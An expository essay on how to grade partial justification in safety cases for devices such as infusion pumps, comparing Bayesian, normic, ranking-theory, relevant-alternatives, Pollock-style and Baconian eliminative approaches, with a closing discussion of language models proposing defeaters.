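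Bloomfield and Rushby illustrate the same point with a card drawn from a full pack. If we learn that the card is an ace, the probability that it is the ace of hearts rises from 1/52 to 1/4. This gives a *J* of 0.65, although the claim that it is the ace of hearts is still probably false. That claim also implies that the card is red, which learning that it is an ace does not support at all. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that when a safety claim has several parts, the evidence must support each of them.

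### Software that passed its tests

Bloomfield and Rushby's December 2025 report gives an example in which the posterior looks excellent but the evidence is weak. The claim is that a piece of software is correct, and the evidence is that it has passed its tests. They analyse the example with a Bayesian belief network, a diagram of uncertain quantities and their dependencies, from which a program can calculate probabilities. They say they "plucked from the air" their input numbers, so the results illustrate a method and are not evidence about any real software.

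The network starts with the specification, the document that describes what the software should do. The specification has a 99% chance of being correct. The software has a 99% chance of being correct if the specification is correct and a 50% chance if it isn't, so the prior probability that the software is correct is about 98.5%. The network also includes the test oracle, which decides whether the software gave the right answer in each test. The oracle is probably good if the specification is correct but almost certainly bad if it isn't, and a bad oracle can pass software that should fail.

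After the software passes its tests, the probability that it is correct is 99.49%. This would meet a threshold of 99%, and because the tests raised the probability, it would also satisfy Neiva and Marks. But Bloomfield and Rushby also report that correct software would pass the tests 98.53% of the time and incorrect software 33.07% of the time, so the likelihood ratio is only about 3.

Of 10,000 pieces of software like this one, about 9,851 would be correct and 149 would not. Testing would pass 9,706 of the correct ones and 49 of the incorrect ones, so about one in 200 of those that pass would be incorrect, which gives the 99.49% figure. Before testing, about one in 67 would be incorrect. The tests therefore remove two-thirds of the doubt, but there was little to begin with. Failing the tests is also a poor reason to reject software, because 145 of the 245 pieces that fail, or 59%, would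 be correct.

An assessor who started with a prior of 50% would be only about 75% confident after seeing the same tests. To reach 99.49%, she would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of nearly 200. *J* does reflect that the tests are weaker evidence than the posterior suggests. It is 0.66, whereas it would be 0.99 if the same posterior had started from a prior of 50%. But the claim that our card is the ace of hearts has almost exactly the same score, and that claim is only 25% likely to be true. The scores match because in each case the evidence supplies about two-thirds of the information in the claim.

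The table of inputs says that incorrect software passes 5% of the time with a good oracle and 30% with a bad one, but no mixture of these rates can produce the published 33%. Those inputs give a pass rate of about 14% for incorrect software, a likelihood ratio of about 7 and a posterior of 99.8%. On these figures, the tests are stronger evidence than Bloomfield and Rushby report, but the prior still accounts for most of the final confidence.

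Bloomfield and Rushby trace the weakness to the oracle, which nobody has checked. They then change the example so that testing begins only after a review has found that the specification is testable, which makes a good oracle more likely. By their figures, incorrect software now passes only 13% of the time. The likelihood ratio of the tests more than doubles, from about 3 to about 7.5, but the posterior rises only from 99.49% to 99.85%, so comparing the posteriors alone could make the review seem hardly worthwhile. The review also adds weight in Keynes's sense, because it examines something that the assessors had taken for granted.

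If we accept the prior, we should be 99.49% confident in the claim, but this posterior doesn't measure how good the tests are. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore recommend that assessors first use a measure such as Good's to check that the evidence discriminates well enough, and only then use the posterior to express their confidence in the claim.

Whether the posterior reflects well on the safety case as a whole depends on where the prior came from. In the example, it comes from the 99% confidence in the specification and the 99% chance that developers who work from a correct specification will write correct software. If the case supports both figures, say with a thorough review of the specification and a long record of similar projects, the prior is part of what the case has established, and it may be a strong case with weak tests. If the assessors assumed both figures, the posterior is still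 99.49%, but nearly all of it comes from what they believed before they read the case.

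## Can justification be graded by something other than probability?

Shogenji replaced the posterior probability with another formula that is also built from probabilities. Other philosophers think a claim can be highly probable without being justified, so some of them grade justification by how much explanation would be needed if the claim turned out to be false. Others grade it by how firmly we should believe the claim, which ways of being wrong the evidence has ruled out, or how strong the weakest step in the argument is.

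### Would a failure need explaining?

Suppose a computer picks its background colour at random whenever it starts, showing red with a probability of one in a million and blue otherwise. Its owner switches it on and leaves the room. Bruce, who knows nothing about the random choice, walks in and sees a blue screen. The owner's evidence makes it 99.9999% likely that the screen is blue. Bruce's evidence makes it less likely than that, because people sometimes hallucinate or misjudge colours in odd lighting. Yet Bruce can simply say that the screen is blue, whereas the owner should say only that it almost certainly is. Martin Smith concludes in *What Else Justification Could Be* that Bruce is justified in believing the screen is blue and the owner is not.

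He explains the difference by supposing that the screen is actually red. Bruce's mistake would then need a special explanation, such as a coloured light shining on the screen, but the owner's would not, because some value had to come up and it could have been the red one. Smith says that evidence "normically supports" a claim if, given that evidence, the claim's being false would need a special explanation.

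Smith (2020), in *The Hardest Paradox for Closure*, grades this support by arranging the situations that fit our evidence in levels, from most to least normal. The evidence supports a claim if the claim is true throughout the first level. The degree of support is the number of levels before the first one where the claim is sometimes false. For example, a pump's valve and backup valve both jamming for unrelated reasons would take more explaining than a single valve jamming. If drug could flow freely only after both had jammed, the evidence would support "no free flow" to a higher degree for this pump than for one without a backup valve.

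A claim with several parts is false only if one of its parts is false, so the evidence supports the whole claim exactly as strongly as it supports the weakest part. If the failure of any of the pump's 100 controls would need a special explanation, the evidence normically supports the claim that all 100 hazards are closed, even if the probability of that claim is only 37%. Smith gives the example of a dinner party that fifty guests have agreed to attend, each of whom is 90% likely to come. Any guest's absence would need an explanation, such as a cold or a car accident, so the host has normic support for believing that everyone will come, even though the probability of that is about one in 200.

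In the earlier paper, Smith left room for a compromise in which a justified belief must also be reasonably probable. By 2020 he was arguing that normic support is enough. He admits that this view has a serious drawback, since it implies that someone who has written a long, carefully checked book is justified in believing it has no errors. But he doubts that this is worse than letting people accept each claim in a set while refusing to accept them all together. A hospital has good reason to prefer the compromise, because the wrong dose harms a patient just as much when the failure has an explanation.

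On Smith's account, how many failure possibilities remain matters less than what kind they are. When two remain, the top claim is justified if each would need a special explanation, and the less abnormal one sets the degree of justification. If either would need no special explanation, the top claim is unjustified, however improbable that failure is.

In *Normalcy, justification, and the easy-defeat problem*, Backes objects that seemingly insignificant evidence can destroy this kind of justification. In one of his cases, Helen, who has a peanut allergy, orders a brownie labelled "peanut free". She then reads that one bag of contaminated flour has gone into circulation. If her brownie did contain peanut, the flour could explain it, so she no longer has normic support for believing the label. Backes thinks she is still justified, because the flour is very unlikely to be in her brownie. Smith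 replies that she isn't, and that it would be rash of her to eat the brownie and irresponsible to offer it to a friend with the same allergy.

He adds that such news does not always have this effect. Suppose Helen owns an apartment in New York and reads that a fire has gutted an apartment somewhere in the city. If she knows hers has sprinklers and safe wiring, she can still believe she has an apartment there, because it would be more normal for a less protected one to burn.

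Smith's reply fits the way regulators handle recalls, but it has an awkward result for safety cases. Suppose a maker publishes records showing that one pump in a million fails at random. Assessors who read them are no longer justified in claiming outright that a given pump will work, though good bench tests might have justified that claim if the maker had never kept records. Smith would tell Helen to settle for a belief about probability, and the maker can do much the same by including the failure rate in its claim.

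Normic support also suggests that the risk of an event could depend on how abnormal it would be, rather than how probable it is. *Varieties of Risk* (Ebert, Smith and Durbach, 2020) describes "checklist reasoning", in which we call a danger low-risk because each way it could come about is low-risk. You might decide that you are unlikely to be late for work because the car is unlikely to break down and the traffic is unlikely to be heavy. This reasoning is a fallacy if risk is probability, since small chances can add up to a large one, but it is valid if risk depends on abnormality. Courts seem to rely on it when they apply the standard of reasonable doubt separately to each element of a crime, such as taking the property and intending to keep it in a theft case. Ebert and colleagues accept that such practices may need reform, and suggest that we may need both notions of risk.

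Jaakko Hirvelä and Niall Paterson object that risks do add up. In *Privileged worlds, additivity and maximal risk*, Smith (2026) argues that a new interpretation of "maximal risk" can partly avoid their criticisms. But harm accumulates whatever we call risk, so a hospital that runs a thousand pumps should expect more accidents than one that runs a single pump, even if every accident would be equally abnormal.

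### How firmly should we believe it?

Wolfgang Spohn's ranking theory has the same rule for claims with several parts, but it starts from belief. It gives each claim a rank, written β, which is a whole number or infinity. A rank of zero means that we do not believe the claim, and higher ranks mean firmer belief. A logical truth has an infinite rank and a contradiction has rank zero. The rank of "A and B" is the lower of the two claims' ranks, a rule that Jonathan Cohen's Baconian grades share.

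Suppose an assessor believes three things about the pump: the valve holds (V), the alarm works (A) and the keypad is safe (K). An auditor then tells her that at least one of these is false, without saying which:

1. Before the audit: β(V) = 4, β(A) = 2, β(K) = 1
2. All three together: β(V and A and K) = min(4, 2, 1) = 1
3. After the audit: β(V) = 3, β(A) = 1, β(K) = 0

The news lowers every rank by the rank of the combined claim, so the assessor gives up only her belief about the keypad. Smith proves that degrees of normic support behave the same way, and he thinks this is sensible. In his example, someone at a party tells a primatologist three claims about primates, one from an encyclopedia, one from a newspaper and one from a conversation. She tells him that something he said is wrong, but leaves before explaining what. He may reasonably give up only the claim he heard in conversation.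 If all three had been equally well supported, he would have had to give up all of them. By the same rule, an assessor who learned that there was a single unidentified error among 100 equally good hazard analyses would have to give up her belief in every one.

The rank of the pump's top claim depends on the failure possibility that the assessor has excluded least firmly. If she has no view about electromagnetic interference, the top claim has rank zero, however firmly she has excluded everything else. More evidence about the valve would not raise it. If she disbelieves in the interference problem to rank 1, she may believe the top claim to rank 1 too.

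Ranks also emerge from a more realistic picture of how people reason. Suppose we use whole numbers to grade a belief by the strength of the reasons a person actually bases it on. If she needs several reasons together, the belief gets the grade of the weakest. If she has independent reasons that would each be enough alone, their grades add up, so reasons of grade 2 and grade 1 together give grade 3. The argument for adding them is that a further reason must contribute something, but no more than its own strength, so on a scale of whole numbers a reason of grade 1 must add exactly 1. These rules can describe people who reason badly, because a poor inference passes on less support. But the grades of an ideal thinker, who draws every logical consequence and makes no mistakes, obey Spohn's rules.

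One objection is that the numbers seem arbitrary, since it is unclear what makes a belief rank 2 instead of 3. Spohn and Matthias Hild replied that we can measure ranks by asking which beliefs a person would keep if she had to give up others one after another. Her answers fix the ranks except for the choice of unit.

A more serious objection for safety cases is that ranks do not reflect how many things could go wrong. People often explain ranks as rough orders of magnitude, so that we disbelieve in a one-in-a-million fault to rank 6. If a system has a million such faults, all independent, we also disbelieve to rank 6 that at least one will happen, though the probability of that is about 63%. A defender can reasonably reply that ranks are a guide to what to believe and that probabilities should be used to predict the number of accidents, but a regulator needs to do both.

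### Which possibilities must we exclude?

In 1970, Fred Dretske described a visitor to a zoo who sees a striped animal in the zebra pen. She hasn't checked whether it is a painted mule, but she still seems to know it is a zebra. Dretske argued that her evidence has to exclude only the relevant alternatives, and in an ordinary zoo a painted mule isn't one. In a similar theory that David Lewis developed in 1996, we know a claim if our evidence eliminates every way it could be false, except those we are properly ignoring.

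Both were theories of knowledge, but the same idea can apply to justification. A claim is then justified if the evidence rules out every relevant way it could be false. The pump's hazard list is in effect a list of relevant alternatives, and when the FDA asks for an argument that the list is complete, it is asking the manufacturer to show that no relevant alternative is missing.

Georgi Gardiner and Sarah Moss have applied the idea to legal proof. Suppose 99 of the 100 prisoners in a yard attack a guard, and a blurred film shows that one stood aside but not which one. A prisoner chosen at random is 99% likely to be guilty, but the evidence does not rule out that he is the one who stood aside. If that possibility is relevant, the prosecution has not proved its case, and the same would be true if only one of 1,000 prisoners had stood aside. Similarly, a safety claim is unjustified if even one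 relevant possibility of failure remains, however improbable it is and however many others the maker has ruled out.

Justification in this sense can come in degrees, even though it sounds all-or-nothing. Gardiner suggests that stricter legal standards require the evidence to rule out possibilities that are more remote. On a scale like this, a safety case could be good enough for a supervised trial on one ward but not for general sale.

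The result then depends on what makes an alternative relevant. On one view, an alternative is relevant if it could easily happen in the circumstances. A painted mule might become relevant if the zoo were short of zebras and had been caught cheating before. Another of Lewis's rules is that we cannot properly ignore a possibility we are paying attention to. That would be a poor rule for safety cases, because a critic could defeat any safety case by mentioning a far-fetched possibility.

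Lewis also thought that when a mistake would be disastrous, we may properly ignore few possibilities, even if we think them unlikely. An assessor might therefore ignore a double-struck key when the pump delivers saline but not when it delivers the heart drug. Those who think stakes affect only what we should do would call the possibility equally relevant in both cases.

The main objection is that assessors can pass almost any case by calling the failures it hasn't ruled out "irrelevant". Defenders can answer that people should settle the test of relevance before they see the results. For example, a regulator could count as relevant any failure that has happened in a similar pump. But many possibilities that are each irrelevant may together be too probable to ignore. The natural repair is to treat "at least one of these will happen" as a relevant alternative. To decide when it is relevant,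 however, we would probably have to estimate how likely it is, so the method would still depend on probability.

### How strong is the weakest step?

Safety engineers took the distinction between rebutting and undercutting defeaters from the philosopher John Pollock. In *Defeasible Reasoning with Variable Degrees of Justification*, Pollock (2001) combines it with the rule that an argument is as strong as its weakest premise or inference if nothing counts against it. He defends this rule with the example of an engineer who calculates the size of a bridge girder from 100 independent measurements. If each measurement is 99% likely to be right, at least one is probably wrong, but the engineer uses them together without hesitation. Pollock concludes that justification does not behave like probability.

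The example is less convincing than it looks, because the engineer does not need to believe that all 100 measurements are exactly right. Engineers expect some measurements to be slightly wrong, so they add safety margins, and the girder will hold if the measurements are close enough.

Pollock also denies that separate arguments for the same conclusion add up, and counts only the strongest. We are usually more confident that an event happened when two witnesses report it than when one does. But in a community where people back each other up only when they are lying, a second report should make us less confident. He thinks we should treat the two reports as a single new piece of evidence and ask how often such pairs are true. Safety engineers face this question when a case has two lines of argument that might share a mistake.

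In his earlier work, Pollock held that a defeater either defeats an argument or has no effect on it. He changed his mind because of lotteries in which the tickets have unequal chances. Suppose ticket 1 has a one-in-a-million chance of winning and nine other tickets share the rest equally. It seems reasonable to conclude that ticket 1 will lose. If 9,999 other tickets share the rest instead, ticket 1 is exactly as unlikely to win, but the other tickets are now unlikely to win too, so it is harder to single out ticket 1 as a loser. Pollock calls a defeater that weakens an argument without defeating it a "diminisher".

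To calculate its effect, he subtracts the strength of the counterargument from the strength of the argument, and counts the result as zero if it would be negative. If an argument rests on a probability *r* of at least one half, its strength is

log [ *r* / (1 − *r*) ]

With logarithms to base 10, the argument that ticket 1 will lose has a strength of 6. The counterargument is that some ticket must win and that all the others will lose. In the small lottery, each of the others has an 89% chance of losing, so the counterargument has a strength of only 0.9. That leaves 5.1, which corresponds to a probability of 99.9992%. In the large lottery, the counterargument has a strength of 4, which leaves 2, or 99%. (Pollock gets 92%, but the chances he gives the tickets in the large lottery add up to only about 11%.)

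Two defeaters can also jointly defeat an argument that neither could defeat alone. Suppose the bench tests support "no free flow" with a strength of 6. A doubt about how the technicians ran the tests undercuts the argument with a strength of 4, and an unreliable report of free flow on a ward rebuts it with a strength of 3. Pollock subtracts both from 6, which leaves the conclusion with no justification.

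A pump with a few weak doubts left can therefore keep a reduced grade. Of the four accounts, this is probably the closest to what engineers mean by "partly justified". But if there were ten undercutting doubts of strength 4 instead of one, Pollock's rule would still subtract only 4. Bloomfield and Rushby's warning that ten residual doubts may be tolerable and a hundred not would make little sense under this rule. Pollock could reply, as he does about witnesses, that many doubts together may amount to a single stronger one. Assessors would then have to work out how strong it is, and his rule includes no method for doing so.

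In *Arguments and Their Strength*, Verheij tries to keep Pollock's reasons and defeaters while using only ordinary probability. He defines the strength of an argument as the probability of its conclusion given its premises. New information is a diminisher if it lowers that probability, and a defeater if it lowers the probability to zero or shows that the premises are false. Ticket 1 has the same chance of losing in both lotteries, so both arguments have a strength of 99.9999%.

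Verheij rejects the weakest-link rule. In his example, the same premises support a claim with a strength of 0.7 and its negation with a strength of 0.3. The rule would give the conjunction of the two a strength of 0.3, although it is a contradiction and has a probability of zero. The example is a little unfair to Pollock, who does not count anything with a probability of 0.5 or less as a reason. But two claims that are each 60% likely may have only a 20% chance of both being true, and the rule would still give their conjunction a strength of 0.6.

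Verheij's version also loses something, because it does not distinguish worthless evidence from weakened evidence. Suppose the technicians tested the wrong valve. Their results are then not evidence that the right valve will hold or that it will fail. Pollock would call the mistake an undercutting defeater. On Verheij's definition it is only a diminisher, because the valve may still hold. An assessor who used his definitions would need to note separately that the test results had become worthless.

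### A random fault and an untested assumption

Suppose a maker has ruled out all but one way its infusion pump could give the next patient the wrong dose. In the first version, a memory chip corrupts the dose at random, in one infusion in a million according to long-term records. In the second, the designers assumed that the casing would block interference from nearby equipment, but nobody has tested this assumption.

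On Smith's normic account, the random fault is the most serious threat to justification. Ebert and colleagues discuss Duncan Pritchard's example of two bombs that are equally likely to explode. One will go off if six particular numbers come up in the national lottery. The other will go off if three bizarre things all happen, including the Queen choosing to speak a sentence of Polish in her next public speech. On the normic account, the lottery bomb is riskier because no lottery result needs a special explanation. Most of the 105 people in their survey judged the risks equal, though people tended to prefer the second bomb. The memory chip is like the lottery bomb. Once the records show that such faults happen now and then, another one needs no special explanation, so on Smith's account the claim that the next patient will get the right dose is unjustified.

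The random fault may be tolerable on the other accounts. An assessor who reads ranks as orders of magnitude can believe the claim to rank 6, though one who treats the fault like a winning lottery ticket should not believe the claim at all. If relevance depends on what really happens, the fault is relevant and blocks the claim, but an assessor might properly ignore something so rare when the pump delivers saline. On Pollock's account, the argument has a strength of 6. If the hospital plans a million infusions, there is a 63% chance that at least one will go wrong, but the counterargument based on that chance has a strength of only about 0.2. The original argument would lose all its strength only if the hospital knew that one of the million infusions was sure to go wrong, as one ticket is sure to win in a fair lottery.

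The untested assumption does badly on all four accounts unless the designers had good reasons for it. If they copied a casing that has worked in many similar pumps, a failure would need explaining, so Smith could call the claim justified without a test, and an assessor could believe it to a positive rank. If the designers merely guessed, the claim has no normic support and a rank of zero. Interference is a known hazard for pumps, so it is a relevant alternative in either case. The claim is then justified only if the record of the earlier casings is good enough to rule out interference. For Pollock, the assumption is a premise, and the argument is no stronger than that premise. If the designers' reasons make it 90% likely that the casing works, the argument has a strength of about 1, even if every other step has a strength of 6.

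The maker can deal with the random fault by changing the claim to "at most one wrong dose in a million infusions". An occasional fault would not make this claim false, and if the long records turned out to be badly wrong, that would need a special explanation. The maker can't do the same for the casing, because nobody knows how often interference would get through, so it has to test the casing or limit the claim to wards without strong transmitters. Even if an assessor thought both failures equally improbable, the hospital would need to know which kind it was accepting.

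## Does ruling out most known ways of failing partly justify the claim?

The maker of our infusion pump has ruled out eight of the ten ways it might fail. According to a theory of evidence called eliminative induction, we are justified in any claim to the extent that we have removed the reasons for doubting it, so a maker who has removed most of them seems to have a partly justified claim. Safety engineers have used the theory to draw diagrams of their doubts and, less successfully, to score safety cases.

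### Bacon's tables and von Frisch's bees

*Defining Baconian Probability for Use in Assurance Argumentation* (Graydon, 2016) traces the method to Francis Bacon's work of 1620. To investigate heat, Bacon's scientist draws up one table of cases where heat is present, such as sunlight and lightning, one of similar cases where it is absent, and one of cases where it is present in different degrees. The scientist then looks for something that appears, disappears, increases and decreases with heat. A single counterexample eliminates a candidate. Bacon thought support for a rule grows with the variety of circumstances in which it has held, and he had little respect for simply listing favourable instances.

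The crash of a Nimrod, a military aircraft, in Afghanistan in 2006 illustrates his point. *Incremental Assurance Through Eliminative Argumentation* (Diemert, Goodenough and colleagues, 2023) recounts the investigators' finding that everyone involved in the aircraft's safety case had assumed it was "safe anyway", because the fleet had flown successfully for 30 years. Those flights were a long list of favourable instances, but nobody had used the safety case to look for circumstances in which the aircraft might fail.

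The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen turned Bacon's idea into a system of grades. Freeman (2006), in *Argument Strength, the Toulmin Model, and Ampliative Probability*, explains it with Cohen's own example, Karl von Frisch's research on whether bees can recognise the colour blue. Bees that return to food on a blue card might be responding to its shade, position or smell instead. Cohen calls these the relevant variables, and each test varies one more of them:

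1. Put food on a blue card and see whether the bees return to it.
2. Surround the card with others in shades from black to white.
3. Vary the card's position as well as the shades around it.
4. Cover the food with glass to remove the smell, and vary this together with shade and position.

If the bees return to the blue card in every test, the hypothesis gets the top grade, 4|4. If they stop at the fourth test, it gets 3|4, because Cohen still counts the tests it passed. Researchers can also narrow a hypothesis that fails. For example, if bees ignored food above a certain height, researchers could restate the claim to cover only food below it.

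Cohen wanted researchers to rank the variables by their power to falsify hypotheses in that field, with the most powerful first. Since each test includes all the variables from the tests before it, a hypothesis with a grade of 3|4 has passed everything that one with 2|4 has passed, and more. Repeating a test can lower the grade by exposing an earlier mistake, but can't raise it. If the pump's maker watched another three hundred nurses on the same quiet ward, it would get a better estimate of how often they double-strike a key there. To raise the grade, it would have to watch nurses in new circumstances, such as at night or in gloves.

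A claim can have a low grade even when there is no reason to think it false. Freeman imagines a pollster who has interviewed five voters, all of whom support Jones. The interviews give the pollster a weak reason to think the next voter will support Jones, and no reason to think the next voter won't. With ordinary probabilities, a low probability for a claim means a high probability for its denial, because the two must add up to one.

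Cohen's method is stricter than counting eliminated possibilities. Suppose assessors ranked the pump's ten failure possibilities by how often each had caused accidents, and the pump's grade was the number its maker had ruled out, starting from the top, before reaching one still open. If double-struck keys, which the maker has not ruled out, came first, the grade would be 0|10, even though the maker has ruled out eight possibilities further down. The grade would be 8|10 only if the two open possibilities came last. Cohen would also want the possibilities tested in combination, since an alarm might withstand interference on mains power but not on a weak battery.

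### Six doubts about a keypad

Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein (2013), in *Eliminative Induction*, adapted the method for safety cases. One of their examples is the claim that the markings on a medical device's keypad are unambiguous. They begin with two ways it could turn out to be false: experts might find an ambiguity when they review the design, or users might make mistakes because they misread the keys. The maker has evidence against both, but each piece of evidence raises doubts of its own:

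| Evidence | Doubt | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Expert review found no ambiguities | The experts reviewed a design that is not the current one | Eliminated |
| Expert review found no ambiguities | The review process was deficient | Eliminated |
| Logs show no user errors | The logs are inaccurate | Eliminated |
| Logs show no user errors | There were too few trials to expose every ambiguity | Eliminated |
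| Logs show no user errors | The users were atypical | Open |
| Logs show no user errors | The conditions of use were atypical | Open |

The full diagram contains eight defeaters, but Goodenough and colleagues count only the six at the ends of its branches, which they call leaves. They stop subdividing when they can think of no further credible doubt. The other two defeaters are the general doubts they began with. Eliminating both doubts about the expert review also eliminates the doubt that the review was meant to settle, so counting that one too would count the same doubt twice. Four of the six leaves have been eliminated, so the claim's grade is 4|6.

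The grade 4|6 does not reduce to 2|3, because 2|3 would suggest that only one doubt was left. Goodenough and colleagues call the second number "not so interesting" and say they care mainly about the doubts that remain. This seems right, because the maker can learn from the two open doubts that it needs to run trials with more typical users in more typical conditions, which it couldn't learn from the grade.

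In their 2012 report, Goodenough and colleagues explain why they prefer the count to an ordinary probability. They imagine a program with four blocks of code, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of containing an error that any run through the block would expose. Before any testing, the program is already 99.6% likely to be free of such errors. A successful test that runs three of the blocks raises this only to 99.9%, but it raises the count from 0|4 to 3|4. The count better shows what the test achieved, but someone deciding whether to use the program would also want to know that it was very probably free of such errors before the test.

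### Why the counts don't add up

Graydon's main objection is that Cohen's grades are ordinal, meaning that they put things in order without measuring the gaps between them. Finishing places in a race are also ordinal. They show who beat whom but not by how much, and it would make no sense to add a first place in one race to a third place in another. Cohen's grades can be compared only between hypotheses that have faced the same ordered tests. Goodenough and colleagues count doubts without ranking them, which gives every doubt equal weight.

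Cohen had considered counting and rejected it, because some variables matter more than others. For example, whether a bird is mating probably matters more to its plumage than the temperature does. He also saw no common unit for comparing tests in different fields. David Schum, who extended Cohen's method to evidence such as witness testimony, added that going from 1|n to 2|n may not be the same improvement as going from 3|n to 4|n. If one system passes three tests and another passes four different ones, the numbers don't show which is better supported.

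Graydon gives an example in which software has passed its tests, but there are two reasons to doubt the results. The engineers may have tested the wrong version, or random memory errors may have corrupted the test report while someone was typing it. Eliminating either doubt gives a grade of 1|2, but a case that still has the first doubt is much weaker than one that still has the second. Goodenough and colleagues accept that doubts differ in importance, but reply that developers wouldn't bother to list trivial ones. Graydon answers that honest developers can still list doubts that differ greatly in importance. Most doubts might be similar enough for this not to matter, but he found no study of whether they are.

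If the units are unequal, arithmetic on them is also suspect. In the example of the four blocks, Goodenough and colleagues combine grades of 3|4, 1|1 and 0|3 for the different kinds of defeater into 4|8. The three doubts graded 0|3 are that the test might have judged the result wrongly, that it might have been run on another version, and that the record of which blocks ran might be wrong. Any of these would undermine the evidence behind the 3|4, so the total of 4|8 doesn't show that four of the eight doubts are settled. Counting only the leaves, as in the keypad example, gives a grade of 1|5.

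Graydon also criticises a method by Duan and colleagues that turns the counts into a probability curve. With *a* doubts eliminated and *b* remaining, it measures uncertainty by the width of the curve between the two points where it changes from bending one way to bending the other:

uncertainty = [2 / (*a* + *b* − 2)] × √[(*a* − 1)(*b* − 1) / (*a* + *b* − 3)]

For the keypad's 4|6, this gives an uncertainty of 0.5. If an analyst splits each of the six doubts into two, the grade becomes 8|12 and the uncertainty falls to about 0.31, even though nobody has collected new evidence.

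fortiss' *Quantitative Assessment of Assurance Cases* describes a software tool that uses this method. In its example, engineers have ruled out 15 of 29 defeaters for the top claim. The tool also lets users give more weight to the more important claims, which partly meets Graydon's objection. But the doubts about any one claim still count equally, and someone has to choose the weights.

Schum sometimes added up the questions a witness had answered satisfactorily, but Graydon thinks he meant this only as an illustration. Graydon suggests keeping a separate grade for each step of the argument. Suppose one witness has grades of 3, 2 and 4 for honesty, objectivity and eyesight, and another has 2, 2 and 3 on the same ordered questions. The first witness is at least as credible, because none of her grades is lower. If the second witness's grade for honesty were 5, we could not rank them. Two safety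 arguments could be compared in the same way if they had the same steps and faced the same ordered doubts.

Graydon does not object to listing doubts and explaining why each can be dismissed. But he recommends giving the counts a name other than "Baconian probability" and warning readers that nobody has validated them. Researchers who want to use the counts would need to show that the benefits outweigh the harm done when a weaker argument gets a higher score.

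A modest kind of partial justification is still possible. If the maker also rules out interference and nothing else changes, it will have removed one more doubt, and we can tell that its case is better without weighing the doubts against each other. But a grade of 9|10 would not show that the pump is better supported than another maker's pump with 7|10, or that its safety claim is nine-tenths of the way to being justified.

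### How many doubts are there?

Even if all doubts mattered equally, people could divide them up differently. The program with four blocks has only two paths through it, and the successful test followed one of them. Counting blocks gives a grade of 3|4, while counting paths gives 1|2. Goodenough and colleagues themselves use this example to warn against comparing grades, and they point out that one doubt remains either way.

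But the number of remaining doubts can also depend on how they are worded. We could combine the keypad's two open doubts into one, that the trials were unlike real use. The grade would then be 4|5, with one doubt left instead of two, but the maker would have the same work to do.

A maker can even get a better grade by collecting less evidence. If the keypad's designers had never thought about user errors, they would have had no logs and no doubts about logs. Only the two doubts about the expert review would have counted, giving a grade of 2|2, which Goodenough and colleagues call total confidence. The designers who considered user errors get a lower grade, although they have more evidence and a better idea of what they don't know.

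### Doubts that nobody has listed

A grade of n|n means only that the developers have eliminated every doubt they thought of. The keypad argument depends on the rule that if the maker has dealt with all the design errors it identified, the design will not cause entry errors. The maker's list contains ambiguous markings, two keys pressed at once, and "bounce", where one press registers twice. But the maker may have missed another error, such as a key that sticks. Goodenough and colleagues therefore include an undercutting defeater, which is the possibility that the list is incomplete.

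This defeater counts the same as any other. Adding it to the pump's list would change the grade from 8|10 to 8|11, however long the maker had searched for hazards. The maker can argue against it, for instance by showing that experienced people used a systematic method. Diemert and colleagues think some doubt will remain even then, and that developers should report it as a risk.

Freeman notes that a grade under Cohen's method may also need revising when a new relevant variable turns up. But Cohen allowed a variable on the list only if it had already falsified some hypothesis in the field. For pumps, records of past failures can show which variables qualify. A new kind of machine may have no such records, so a short list of doubts may reflect inexperience with the machine more than its safety.

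Since 2023, researchers have asked language models to suggest doubts that people might miss. Most of these projects use eliminative argumentation, according to *LLMs as Judges* (2025). *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) calls the approach promising but says its coverage is limited and it still relies on human judgement.

That judgement is not very consistent. *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner, 2026) analyses 172 doubts that GPT-4 raised about two industrial safety cases, one for a car's adaptive cruise control and one for the system that protects the Large Hadron Collider. Two reviewers marked each doubt from 0 to 2 on how well it explained what was wrong, where, and why it mattered. Cohen's kappa, the standard measure of agreement, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.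 The reviewers' highest kappa was 0.442, and it was slightly below zero for how well the cruise control doubts explained why the problem mattered.

Rohlinger and colleagues then trained a program to do the marking, and report an average score of 0.84 out of 1 on cases where the reviewers had disagreed. The score appears to count a match with either reviewer, which makes a high score easier to get. In these cases, neither reviewer gave a 0 for "what" or "why", so every disagreement about them was between a 1 and a 2, and a program that always gave a 2 would have matched one reviewer every time. Their program gave a 2 about 92% of the time, and its scores against each reviewer separately were between 0.43 and 0.69.

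GPT-4 is several generations old, and newer models would probably produce better doubts. But marks for a doubt's clarity do not measure whether it is true or whether the engineers had missed it. Rohlinger and colleagues also cite Graydon's 2025 warning that researchers often use "defeater" to mean a hazard instead of a flaw in reasoning, and that a generic search for defeaters may not replace safety analysis.

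Language models also make it easy to inflate the count. A maker could ask one for a hundred easily dismissed doubts, dismiss them all, and raise its grade from 8|10 to 108|110.

### Keeping the list without the score

The obvious remedy is to treat the list as a record of remaining work. In *Defeater Cards*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) reviewed 46 papers and found that engineers document defeaters inconsistently, which makes it easier to game an audit. They propose a standard card for each doubt that records who found it and how, how severe and likely it is, what the developers did about it, what risk remains and when to review it again. An auditor could then see at once that the hundred extra doubts were trivial. They have tried the cards on two examples but have not yet tested whether the cards help auditors make better decisions.

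Some companies already use the method without calculating a score. BlackBerry QNX, which makes operating systems for safety-critical products, switched from Bayesian belief networks to eliminative induction for its 2018 certification. The company says the new approach is "still not quantitative" but makes the assurance case more honest, because engineers can question the structure of the argument as well as the evidence.

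Diemert and colleagues replace the count with levels of confidence: unknown, low, moderate or high. Two of the colleagues, Goodenough and Weinstock, had helped devise the count a decade earlier. Their method, incremental assurance, is meant for cases that developers submit before all the evidence is in. The developers write down in advance how confident they would be, given each combination of evidence, that a doubt is resolved. For example, someone might doubt that a sorting routine is free of defects. Code inspection and tests would together give moderate confidence, and adding a formal proof would give high confidence. If the proof isn't ready, the developers report moderate confidence in the case and note that the proof is missing.

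This is closer to Cohen's system than the counts were, because the evidence for the higher level includes all the evidence for the lower one. Low confidence in one part of the argument also limits confidence in the claims that depend on it. In an example from air traffic control, the claim is that no two aircraft in the same airspace will share an identification code for long. Part of the evidence comes from simulations, but nobody has yet checked whether they cover all the hazardous scenarios, so the developers have low confidence in their breadth. They therefore can't be highly confident that the system will detect duplicate codes in time, however well it does in other tests.

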